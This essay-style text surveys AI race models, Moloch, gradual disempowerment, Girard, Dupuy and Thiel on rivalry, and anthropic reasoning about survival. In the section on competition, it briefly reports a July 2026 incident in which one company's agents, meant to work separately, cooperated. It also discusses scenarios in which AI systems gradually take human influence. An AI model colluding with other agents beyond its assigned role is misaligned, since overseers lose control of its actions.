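Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only their own when μ and enmity are both low.

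Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real race, so the percentages show only how the risk changes with each factor. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and each team sets its precautions once and can't respond to what the others do.

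### When shared danger slows a race

Real companies can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race forever. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, without any government forcing it to. In between, both racing and restraint are stable.

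This is the best theoretical reason to think that rivals might stop themselves. However, a risk that the firms consider low may alarm everyone else. In the model, holding back together is more profitable than racing together only if the yearly hazard from racing exceeds (1 − *g*) times the growth rate of profits at full speed, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and *g* is one half, the hazard has to exceed 5% a year. At 4% the firms would keep racing, and the chance of disaster within 20 years would be about 55%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted some of the harm to society.

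Secrecy has the opposite effect here from in the earlier model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. The two results are compatible. When teams choose only once, knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to gamble. In a long race, knowing about a rival's progress also lets each firm punish the other for speeding up.

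Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to calculate how much racing speeds up AI development. The model follows three laboratories from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a shared limit on research would extend that to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimates.

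The calculation is more useful for explaining why the laboratories race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates) by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the hazard it adds would together explain forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so the prize for arriving first has to explain the rest. Gan also finds that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound them all.

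### Meditations on Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander extended the idea of a race trap to much of human life in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god whom the poet Allen Ginsberg used as a symbol of modern civilization. Alexander uses the name for systems that nearly everyone inside them dislikes but no one can change alone. In these systems, competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, and the others must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up about as competitive as before, relative to the others, but without the thing they sacrificed. His examples include arms races, sweatshops and cancer, in which cancerous cells outgrow the cooperative ones until the body dies and they die with it.

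Alexander then asks why life isn't already much worse, and finds four things that hold destructive competition back:

- **Spare resources.** When there is plenty to go round, people can spend time on art or kindness and still survive.
- **Physical limitations.** A slave owner who never let people sleep would get less work out of them.
- **The need to satisfy human wants.** A coffee grower has to attract workers and please customers.
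- **Coordination.** Laws, customs and institutions can punish anyone who makes the destructive choice.

He thinks technology weakens all of these except coordination, which it might help or harm.

His claim about spare resources doesn't fit the record so far, since output has grown much faster than population for two centuries. But his argument is about a future in which competitors can copy themselves. Raising a person takes about twenty years, while a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a free chip, so the number of AI workers could grow until they used up the available resources. Because every copy needs chips and electricity, his argument is about where growth might end and is little help in predicting the next few years.

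His argument is stronger for physical limitations, since people invent many technologies to get around them. Software, for example, doesn't tire or fall ill. But new technologies have their own limits, and slow experiments delay reckless AI companies as well as careful ones.

The need to satisfy human wants matters most in the case of AI. A grower who buys coffee-picking robots no longer has to treat pickers well, and pickers without wages can't buy much coffee. Past automation didn't push people out of the economy this way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Alexander's prediction therefore depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work, not just in particular tasks as earlier machines did.

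He also assumes fiercer competition than most organizations face. Many companies have loyal customers, patents or comfortable profits, so they can keep some scruples. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that much of the pessimism goes away if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish.

In the two-developer game, the effect of that 5% depends on whom the developer cares about. A developer who gave a rival's gains 5% of the weight of its own would still go fast. If it gave the same weight to the outsiders' million units, it would count each fast choice as a loss of 500 units and stop immediately. A little concern for strangers is therefore enough to stop a developer who believes in the risk, but it has no effect on one who thinks the risk is zero, and a single developer like that could cause a catastrophe.

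### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition could lead to catastrophe without a war, a sudden AI takeover or a single ruinous invention. They count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive and live comfortably.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI did their work better and more cheaply, that reason would disappear. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and investors will move their money to the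 faster company.

Losses in one area then spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A state that lives on taxes from those companies needs its citizens' consent less, and AI may also give the state more influence over their beliefs. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes they don't control. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could plausibly end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

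The argument explains well why no single decision would look like the moment to stop. But it holds only if people keep losing power without using what they have left. Voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still control the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted.

Oil states are a partial test of what happens when governments depend less on their citizens for money, because oil income requires few workers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of that dependence. Even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, however, and AI might eventually replace those too.

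### How competition can protect people

Rivals also check one another by exposing each other's failures, and they can band together against one that tries to dominate. Unlike the limitless rivalry that the French thinker René Girard described, the race trap doesn't require hatred, so its players have reason to stop once racing no longer benefits them.

Nuclear deterrence is the most important example. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, probably in part because of fear of retaliation. But deterrence fails if a state can strike first without suffering retaliation, or if the victim doesn't know who attacked. AI could make either more likely, by helping to locate hidden submarines or by making attacks harder to trace, as with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to extend deterrence to AI, with the United States and China each threatening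 to sabotage the other's data centres. These threats could only stop projects that the other side detected in time, and they wouldn't prevent accidents.

Courts and customers can also make recklessness expensive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the two-developer game, a fine of 5 for going fast would be enough to make both developers careful. Airlines compete hard and are still very safe, partly because a crash leads to lawsuits and drives away customers.

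However, airlines improve by learning from crashes, and no court could collect damages after a catastrophe. Even in a lesser disaster, a company can't lose more than it owns. Liability therefore works best where recklessness also causes smaller accidents that victims can trace to a company. Customers have even less influence if the danger arises in a laboratory before there is a product they can refuse to buy, as it did in July.

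One argument is that rivalry among many competitors will stop any one AI system from taking over. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator on AI (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), defended it in a November 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira. By Shapira's account, Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year, but thinks the market will keep any one system from dominating, because somebody has to pay for every data centre. Shapira reports Narayanan's probability of doom by 2050 as "literally zero", though in the debate Narayanan said it was probably 0% and perhaps 5% at the high end.

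Rivals have time to catch up if progress has to wait for new data centres and power stations. They would have much less time if better software alone could produce rapid gains, because a leader could pull ahead using the chips it already had. The argument also depends on AI systems remaining rivals. In the July incident, agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated. They all belonged to one company, so the incident doesn't show that competing companies' systems would do the same, but it does show that having many AI systems isn't enough to keep them in check.

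Competition could end badly even if Narayanan is right that no single AI will dominate. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a dominant AI, and adding competitors raises the risk in Gan's calculations and in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Small risks add up across developers, as they do across would-be attackers, so having more developers would be safer only if each did correspondingly less dangerous work or if they kept one another careful.

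## Girard, Dupuy and Thiel on rivalry without limits

Companies in a race trap compete for a prize. René Girard (1923–2015), a French literary scholar and anthropologist who taught at Stanford, thought that in much human rivalry, people become more focused on each other than on the prize, so they have no natural stopping point. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy applied this idea to economics and nuclear weapons. The American investor Peter Thiel uses it to argue that stopping technology may be more dangerous than continuing.

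### How copying leads to killing

Girard held that, beyond basic needs such as food and sleep, people learn what to want by copying others. He called this *mimetic desire*. For example, a child ignores a toy until another child picks it up. The first child then reaches for it, the second holds on more tightly, and each becomes surer that the toy is worth having. Eventually they may forget the toy and care only about winning, and by then they behave almost identically.

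There is good evidence that people copy one another's tastes. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became much more popular. But people had no reason to fight over the songs, because one person's download takes nothing from anyone else. Copying turns into rivalry when people want something they can't share, such as land or the top position in a group.

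People also copy violence. When one family takes revenge for an injury, the other retaliates. Girard thought this could destroy a small society without police or courts, and that the societies that survived had accidentally found a way to stop it. Accusations spread by imitation too, so a frightened crowd could suddenly agree that one person was to blame for everything. Killing that person brought peace, because everyone now had the same enemy. The crowd took the peace as proof of the victim's guilt, and often came to worship the victim whose death had saved it. Religion then made the peace last through rituals that repeated the killing in a controlled form and prohibitions that kept people away from whatever they were likely to fight over.

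This account of how religion began is very hard to test, because the first killings would have happened long before anyone could record them, but later societies offer some indirect evidence. Joseph Watts and colleagues (2016) compared 93 traditional cultures of the Pacific and Southeast Asia and found human sacrifice in 40 of them, including 18 of the 27 with the strongest class divisions but only 5 of the 20 most equal ones. This suggests that rulers used sacrifice to frighten their subjects, which is different from a community using it to avoid destroying itself. Girard could reply that animal sacrifice served the same purpose elsewhere, but his theory predicts less with each substitute he allows.

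### How the brake failed

A scapegoat brings peace only as long as people believe the scapegoat is guilty. Girard argued that the Bible, especially the story of the Crucifixion, takes the victim's side and shows that the victim was innocent. Over many centuries, people began to suspect that other victims were innocent too. Burning a "witch" can't bring peace to a town once people there know she is just an unpopular neighbour.

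In *On War and Apocalypse*, a First Things essay drawn from his late work, Girard writes that this release from sacrifice let people invent science, technology and "all the best and worst of culture". People who no longer blame a plague on a witch can look for its natural cause. Once the old prohibitions weaken, people can also compete openly for wealth, which markets require but many older societies discouraged for fear of conflict. But the same change removed the protection against runaway violence. In a passage quoted by Lysenko (2023), in *Violence Today*, Girard says that the modern world produces more victims than any earlier age and also saves more, so that there is "more good and more evil than ever before". Bi, in *Completing Girard*, explains that for Girard both the good and the evil come from imitation, since people imitate inventors and benefactors as readily as enemies.

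The dates are a problem for the historical part of this theory. In *The Scapegoat* (1982), Girard wrote that people invented science because they had stopped hunting witches, not the other way round. But European witch trials peaked in the decades around 1600, when Galileo and Johannes Kepler did their most important work. Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619, while his mother was fighting an accusation of witchcraft. Science and the decline of persecution may still have reinforced each other later.

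The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whom Lysenko compares with Girard, had a simpler explanation of why modern violence is so destructive. He thought that people are no worse than their ancestors but have far more powerful tools. His explanation doesn't depend on any theory of scapegoats, but Girard's work explains more about why rivals keep escalating when both would gain by stopping.

### Clausewitz and the escalation to extremes

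Girard's last major book, *Battling to the End* (2007, in English 2010), is a series of conversations with the writer Benoît Chantre about Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, Clausewitz reasoned that each side in a war forces the other to use more violence, in theory without limit. Girard adopted Clausewitz's phrase for this, the *escalation to extremes*, and saw it as mimetic rivalry, with armies in place of the two children.

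Clausewitz added that real wars usually stop short of the extreme. Armies can't deliver all their force in a single blow, the loser can hope to recover later, and governments fight for limited political aims. Girard thought Clausewitz had seen something terrible in war's tendency toward the extreme and then looked away. In Girard's view, politics could no longer contain violence, and people had become able to destroy themselves just when they had lost the rituals that once restrained their violence.

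Nuclear weapons make Clausewitz's limits less reliable, because a nuclear war could do most of its damage within hours and the loser might never recover. Escalation would be harder to stop once it had begun, but it could still be rare. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, so the largest arms race in history has partly reversed. Girard called the attacks of 11 September 2001 a new stage of escalation and was certain that worse would follow, but no terrorist attack since has killed as many people. These facts count against his claim that escalation is becoming the only law of history.

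Girard's remedy was for people to renounce retaliation completely, which he did not expect them to do. Some of his admirers found this hard to accept. Church Life Journal's *The Revelation Failed*, written by an old friend of his, calls his argument for catastrophe circular. When Chantre asked why events had to take an apocalyptic turn, Girard answered that the Gospels say so and that it had become obvious. The friend objects that Girard took the disasters from the Gospels, left out the hope that comes with them, and presented the hopelessness as a scientific result. If learning the truth about scapegoats removed the brake on rivalry, it also isn't clear why a theory that teaches more people that truth should help.

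### Dupuy on how the economy contains violence

Dupuy develops a more hopeful part of the theory. In *The Mark of the Sacred* (2008), he points out that a ritual sacrifice contains violence in both senses of the word. It holds violence in check and also has violence inside it, because it uses a small killing to prevent a larger one. In *Economy and the Future* (2012), he argues that the economy now contains violence in place of sacrifice. He draws on Adam Smith, who observed that people pursue riches largely because others admire the rich. Envy that might once have led to a feud now leads people to work longer hours or open a competing shop. The rivalry remains, though, and can break out again when the economy fails to hold it in check.

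On this view, the mutual gains from progress offer some protection, but not dependable protection. In 1910 Norman Angell's bestseller *The Great Illusion* argued that trade and finance had made war between the great powers unprofitable even for the winner. Angell was largely right, but the great powers still went to war four years later.

The protection may also depend on growth. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford who wrote *How Progress Ends*, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that when an economy stops growing, it eventually becomes a zero-sum game, and so does politics, because people can then improve their lives only at someone else's expense. Suppose two groups each have an income of 50. If the economy grows by 2% a year, their total income reaches about 122 after ten years, so one group can rise to 65 while the other rises to 57. Without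 growth, if one group rises to 65, the other falls to 35.

The historical evidence for Frey's point is mixed. The Nazi Party's share of the German vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, during the Great Depression. The Depression was a sudden collapse, however, and long stagnation may have milder effects. Japan has remained a peaceful democracy despite very slow economic growth since the early 1990s.

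Frey blames stagnation mainly on established companies and institutions that block new ideas, and he thinks rivalry between states has often removed them. Craft guilds controlled production in much of Europe until governments needed to keep up with foreign competitors. Prussia abolished its guilds after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. If Frey is right, the rivalry that Girard feared also helps keep economies from becoming zero-sum. Frey also mentions a safer route, in which an organized public demands reform, as Americans did in the late nineteenth century.

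#### Enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy's *How to Think About Catastrophe*, published in French in 2002, asks why people do so little about disasters they know to be possible, and answers that they don't believe what they know. A disaster seems impossible until it happens, and afterwards it seems normal. Someone whose warning prevents a disaster also ends up looking foolish, because the disaster never happened.

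Dupuy proposes *enlightened doomsaying*, in which people think of the catastrophe as their fixed destiny and of its failure to arrive as a lucky accident that they must keep extending. Ordinary planning instead assigns probabilities to many possible futures, which he thinks makes the unlikely ones easy to dismiss. People who were completely certain of the catastrophe would have no reason to act, so he leaves a slight possibility that it won't happen. He likes to retell a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning for people who will die in the flood tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the mourning will turn out to be false.

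Dupuy thinks nuclear deterrence has worked in this way. He thinks leaders were careful much more because annihilation felt like a fate that any accident could trigger than because they had calculated the consequences. This is plausible as psychology, but treating a disaster as fate is a poor guide to choosing between dangers. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is destined will want to stop the research, but people who see global tyranny as the destined disaster will refuse to give anyone the power to do that.

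### Thiel's two dangers

Peter Thiel has argued for fearing the tyranny. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments and armies, and he was a friend of Girard's. He lectures on the Antichrist, in Christian tradition a false saviour who rules before the end of the world. Thiel uses the word to mean a person, a type of person or a political system.

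In the first part of an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel follows Girard in treating biblical prophecy as a prediction of what people will probably do when their weapons keep improving but human nature stays the same. He takes nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI weapons seriously, and said that those who urge caution about AI were winning the argument. He also wants to count totalitarian world government among the dangers, because nobody could reverse it. It would have no foreign rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

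To explain how such a government could arise, Thiel starts with two novels from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man takes over the world, but neither author explains convincingly why everyone gives in. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people would give in out of fear. Since 1945 they have known that technology could kill them all, so a leader who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Saint Paul's letters, could obtain powers that nobody would have granted in 1750. Thiel sees Bostrom's case for global governance as a modern version of this offer, although Bostrom did not say that the benefits of global governance outweigh its dangers.

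Thiel made this argument more aggressively in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

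Thiel believes a mild form of this has already happened. In a New York Times interview reproduced in The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican*, he says the world has submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years and has stagnated as a result. Like Frey, he expects a society without growth to become zero-sum, and he thinks it would then become more autocratic. Frey agrees that barriers to new technology can outlast their purpose, because established companies take them over. But he blames those companies more than safety campaigners, and he does not think every technology is good.

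Thiel has been less clear about how much worse a world government would be than the other dangers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, recorded in February 2024, he called it at least as scary as the rest. By October he thought people should worry about it far more, because nobody was worried about it. Neglect is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. It is also doubtful that this danger is neglected. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that David Gibson, a scholar of religion at Fordham University, replied that the end times may be the central theme of American Christianity.

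Thiel prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to "one world or none", a slogan from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, because nobody wants either the Antichrist or Armageddon. He says he is looking for a third way, and suggests keeping nation states, having sceptics of free trade negotiate trade treaties, and continuing to develop technology while admitting that it is dangerous. None of this explains how to stop an engineered pandemic or an arms race in AI, and an argument against world government, however good, does not reduce those dangers.

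### The restrainer

Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions an unnamed force that holds back the "lawless one" until the appointed time. The Greek word for it is *katechon*, "that which restrains". Many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, revived the idea in the twentieth century. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's work decades ago.

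Thiel thinks that anti-communism played this role during the Cold War and that the United States is the obvious candidate now. But The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him conceding in San Francisco that a power too weak to become the Antichrist would probably not be much good as a katechon either. He described America as the natural candidate for both.

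This concession weakens his case against relying on a strong authority. A country that can stop anyone else from ruling the world needs armies, spies and control over international finance, and with those it could try to rule the world itself. Bostrom's global authority has the same problem. Thiel doesn't say how to tell when a restrainer has become a tyrant, though he thinks American presidential elections matter a great deal because of this risk. Elections are a safeguard only as long as the government continues to hold them.

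Some readers of Girard think he would have rejected the idea. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that all his writing strips violence of its sacred prestige, so his work can't be used to bless a violent power for keeping order. Girard's own essay is less clear-cut, since it calls the Roman Empire evil in itself but indispensable for its time, and better than total destruction. He could therefore accept a restrainer as useful without regarding it as holy.

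### The replies from Rome

In March 2026 Thiel gave four more lectures near the Vatican. Catholic universities initially linked to the event later denied official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on technology, argued in an essay that Thiel is a heretic, as Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) recounts.

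Fortune (2026) reported that *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, criticized Thiel on more political grounds. It said that his description of the Antichrist would fit anyone who sets limits on progress, and that he would replace democracy with a very rich elite that claims to protect humanity from the Antichrist. Thiel's argument that an elite could gain power through fear of Armageddon also applies to his own position, because an elite could use fear of the Antichrist in the same way.

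Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) about AI, in May 2026. Christopher Hale, a Catholic political consultant who admires the pope, said in The Contrarian's *The Original Sin of Silicon Valley* that the encyclical asks governments to actively regulate AI so that the technology serves people and does not dominate them. *Pope Leo XIV Just Quoted The Lord of the Rings*, from Hale's newsletter Letters from Leo, describes the encyclical as the Vatican's answer to Thiel. That is an inference, though several Catholic commentators share it.

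Thiel responded in lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October. Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon* reports that, in recordings obtained by Politico, he said the pope had taken up AI to distract from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. The timing makes this unlikely. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* points out that Leo said on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, that AI was one reason he chose his name.

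The more important disagreement is whether regulation leads to tyranny. A law that makes companies test their AI models is very far from a world state, and Thiel has to show why one would lead to the other. The record since 1945 does not support him. Fear of nuclear war produced treaties and inspectors, but the world still has nearly 200 separate states. During the COVID-19 pandemic, frightened people did accept severe restrictions within weeks, as he would predict. But national governments imposed those restrictions, often against the interests of their neighbours, and most later lifted them.

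#### The objection from his investments

Fortune (2026) observed in July that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel. He invests in AI and military technology, so he benefits if the public comes to see regulation as sinister. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The columnist Ross Douthat raised a more serious problem in the New York Times interview, when he asked whether the Antichrist might use the tools that Palantir builds. Thiel answered that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing. But he had already agreed in the Hoover interview that a worldwide surveillance state is now plausible, and technological progress has made it so. A tyrant could ban only the research that threatened the regime and keep improving surveillance technology. Continued progress could therefore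 make a permanent tyranny easier to establish, even if stagnation would make people more willing to accept one.

### Which claims evidence can test

Researchers can test whether people copy desires, whether long stagnation makes countries more autocratic, and whether frightened people give up powers that they never get back. Other claims are matters of faith that no observation could confirm: that Christ's death revealed the truth about violence, that America is the katechon, and that the Antichrist comes before Armageddon.

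Some claims look like history or psychology but are just as hard to refute. In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe argued in the magazine *First Things* that Pope Benedict XVI secretly believed he was living in the end times. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI’s Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* objects that the argument "cannot lose", because it treats Benedict's silences as confirmation. Girard comes close to the same mistake when he writes that the clearer the danger becomes, the more strongly people refuse to see it. On that view, calm and alarm would both fit his theory, so neither would be evidence for it.

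Thiel's main comparison, between catastrophe and permanent tyranny, doesn't need any theology. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe this century is 20% without a world government, and that a world government would cut this to 5% but bring a separate 30% chance of permanent tyranny. It would remove 15 percentage points of one danger and add 30 of the other, so it would be worth having only if permanent tyranny were less than half as bad as catastrophe. If half of such tyrannies eventually collapsed and did no lasting harm, the added danger would fall to 15 points, and a world government would be worth having as long as permanent tyranny were even slightly less bad than catastrophe. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, and Thiel's conclusion depends most on his belief that such a government could never be reversed.

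## What survival so far does and does not show

People have feared new technology for centuries, and most predictions of disaster have failed. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply and keep most people poor. Over the next two centuries, population and incomes both grew faster than ever. Paul Ehrlich lost his bet that metal prices would rise. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Optimists conclude that today's warnings also deserve little weight.

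Bostrom accepts part of this, since as far as he can tell no human civilization has destroyed itself with its inventions. But inventions have destroyed other people's civilizations. European ships and weapons destroyed many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, and better technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* replace the Neanderthals. The inventors in those cases lived elsewhere, but today's civilization covers the whole planet, so its inventors would be among the victims.

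The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because most of them concerned harms much smaller than the end of civilization. The English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s feared for their wages. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the idea that humanity could die out from natural causes only to the later nineteenth century. Some frightening forecasts were also right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, 31 years before Hiroshima.

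Before 1945, nobody had a weapon that could threaten civilization everywhere. Thousands of years of earlier survival are therefore not evidence of what happens when people have one, and the relevant record is only about 80 years long.

### What eighty years can rule out

Suppose two yearly hazard rates, 0.1% and 2%, seem equally likely at the start. Civilization has a 92% chance of lasting 80 years at the lower rate and a 20% chance at the higher one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, weights each possibility by how well it predicted what happened. The new probability of the 2% rate is

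(0.5 × 0.199) / (0.5 × 0.199 + 0.5 × 0.923) ≈ 0.18

Survival has therefore cut the probability of the dangerous rate from 50% to about 18%. That is a reason for optimism, but the remaining 18% still accounts for four fifths of the average hazard, which is now about 0.44% a year. The chance of catastrophe in the next 80 years is about 21%. These figures depend on the starting probability, and someone who was 90% sure of the 2% rate in 1945 should still think it 66% likely.

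| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of surviving 80 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Eighty years of survival are enough to rule out the yearly rates at the top of the table. They also refute Snow's prediction that a nuclear weapon would almost certainly go off within a decade, which implied a yearly chance of over a third. But they barely help distinguish a yearly rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, even though the chance of lasting a thousand years is 37% at the first rate and 90% at the second.

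### The anthropic shadow

A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so every living person will look back on a past without one, however dangerous that past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped them out. The "shadow" in the title is the part of possible history that no survivor could see.

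Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in any million years is 50%, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, which would kill everyone on 450 of them. People would remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate that survivors observe. This gap grows as the event gets deadlier, and they conclude that the historical record should give no confidence about events that nobody could survive.

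In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators could not destroy the world, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues replied that we would find the Earth intact whether or not such collisions were dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom had already suggested in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that our existence doesn't seem to rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilized every 10,000 years and the Earth has been extremely lucky.

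Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural dangers, but people have also applied the argument to the Cold War. On this view, even if nuclear war had killed everyone in 99% of possible histories, we would still find ourselves in one of the others, so our survival is no evidence about how likely such a war was.

#### The case against the shadow

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that we can learn a great deal from our survival about how common fatal events are. A woman whose fishing net has six-inch holes learns little about small fish from catching only large ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the six-inch holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the shadow argument, our situation is like the first case, but Thomas thinks it is more like the second, because the fact that anyone is still here is evidence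 that fatal events are rare.

The shadow argument leaves out how unlikely people would be to survive if eruptions were frequent. In the volcano example, suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption. The shadow argument suggests that the true chance per period could be 1 in 2, although the record shows 1 in 11. Among planets with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. But people have a 39% chance of lasting all eleven periods if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, and only a 0.14% chance if it is 1 in 2. Survival is therefore 281 times as likely at 1 in 11, and dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1 in 11.

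Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She would conclude from the record that eruptions are uncommon. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should reach the same conclusion.

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed to estimate its yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. They worried that the anthropic shadow might distort this estimate, but Thomas finds that it doesn't once the calculation includes all the evidence.

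Jessica Taylor makes a similar case about the Cold War in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She supposes that it was equally likely to have had a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction. People had a 1% chance of surviving in the dangerous case and a 90% chance in the safer one, so survival favours the safer case by 90 to 1. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but Taylor shows that two competing assumptions both give this ratio. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random person from whichever world is real, while the self-indication assumption first gives more weight to worlds with more people.

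#### Where the dispute stands

The best reply to Taylor appears in the online discussion *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* ("SSA" is the self-sampling assumption). The reply is that if there are many inhabited planets, and you think of yourself as a random member of only the people who live after nuclear weapons were invented, then your survival is no evidence of safety. Taylor answers that this is an odd group to choose, and that if people may define the group by when they live, they can also avoid other conclusions that are supposed to follow from SSA.

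Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the anthropic shadow. He thinks it usually shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which leaves at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, our survival gives no reason to think such a catastrophe is overdue.

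The critics have the better argument, because a dangerous world rarely produces people with a long, quiet past.

Thomas concedes that his result depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which is disputed. But the defenders have to make an unusual choice about whom to count, and they have given little reason for it.

The dispute hardly matters for catastrophes that would leave survivors to record them, as a collapse of civilization probably would. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that if nuclear wars were common but seldom killed everyone, most people in dangerous worlds would live after one and could find its traces. We find no such traces, so our survival counts as evidence, though the main limit on this evidence is that it covers only 80 years.

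### Near misses

People survive near misses and can count them, so these events can add to the evidence from survival alone. However, it is hard to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

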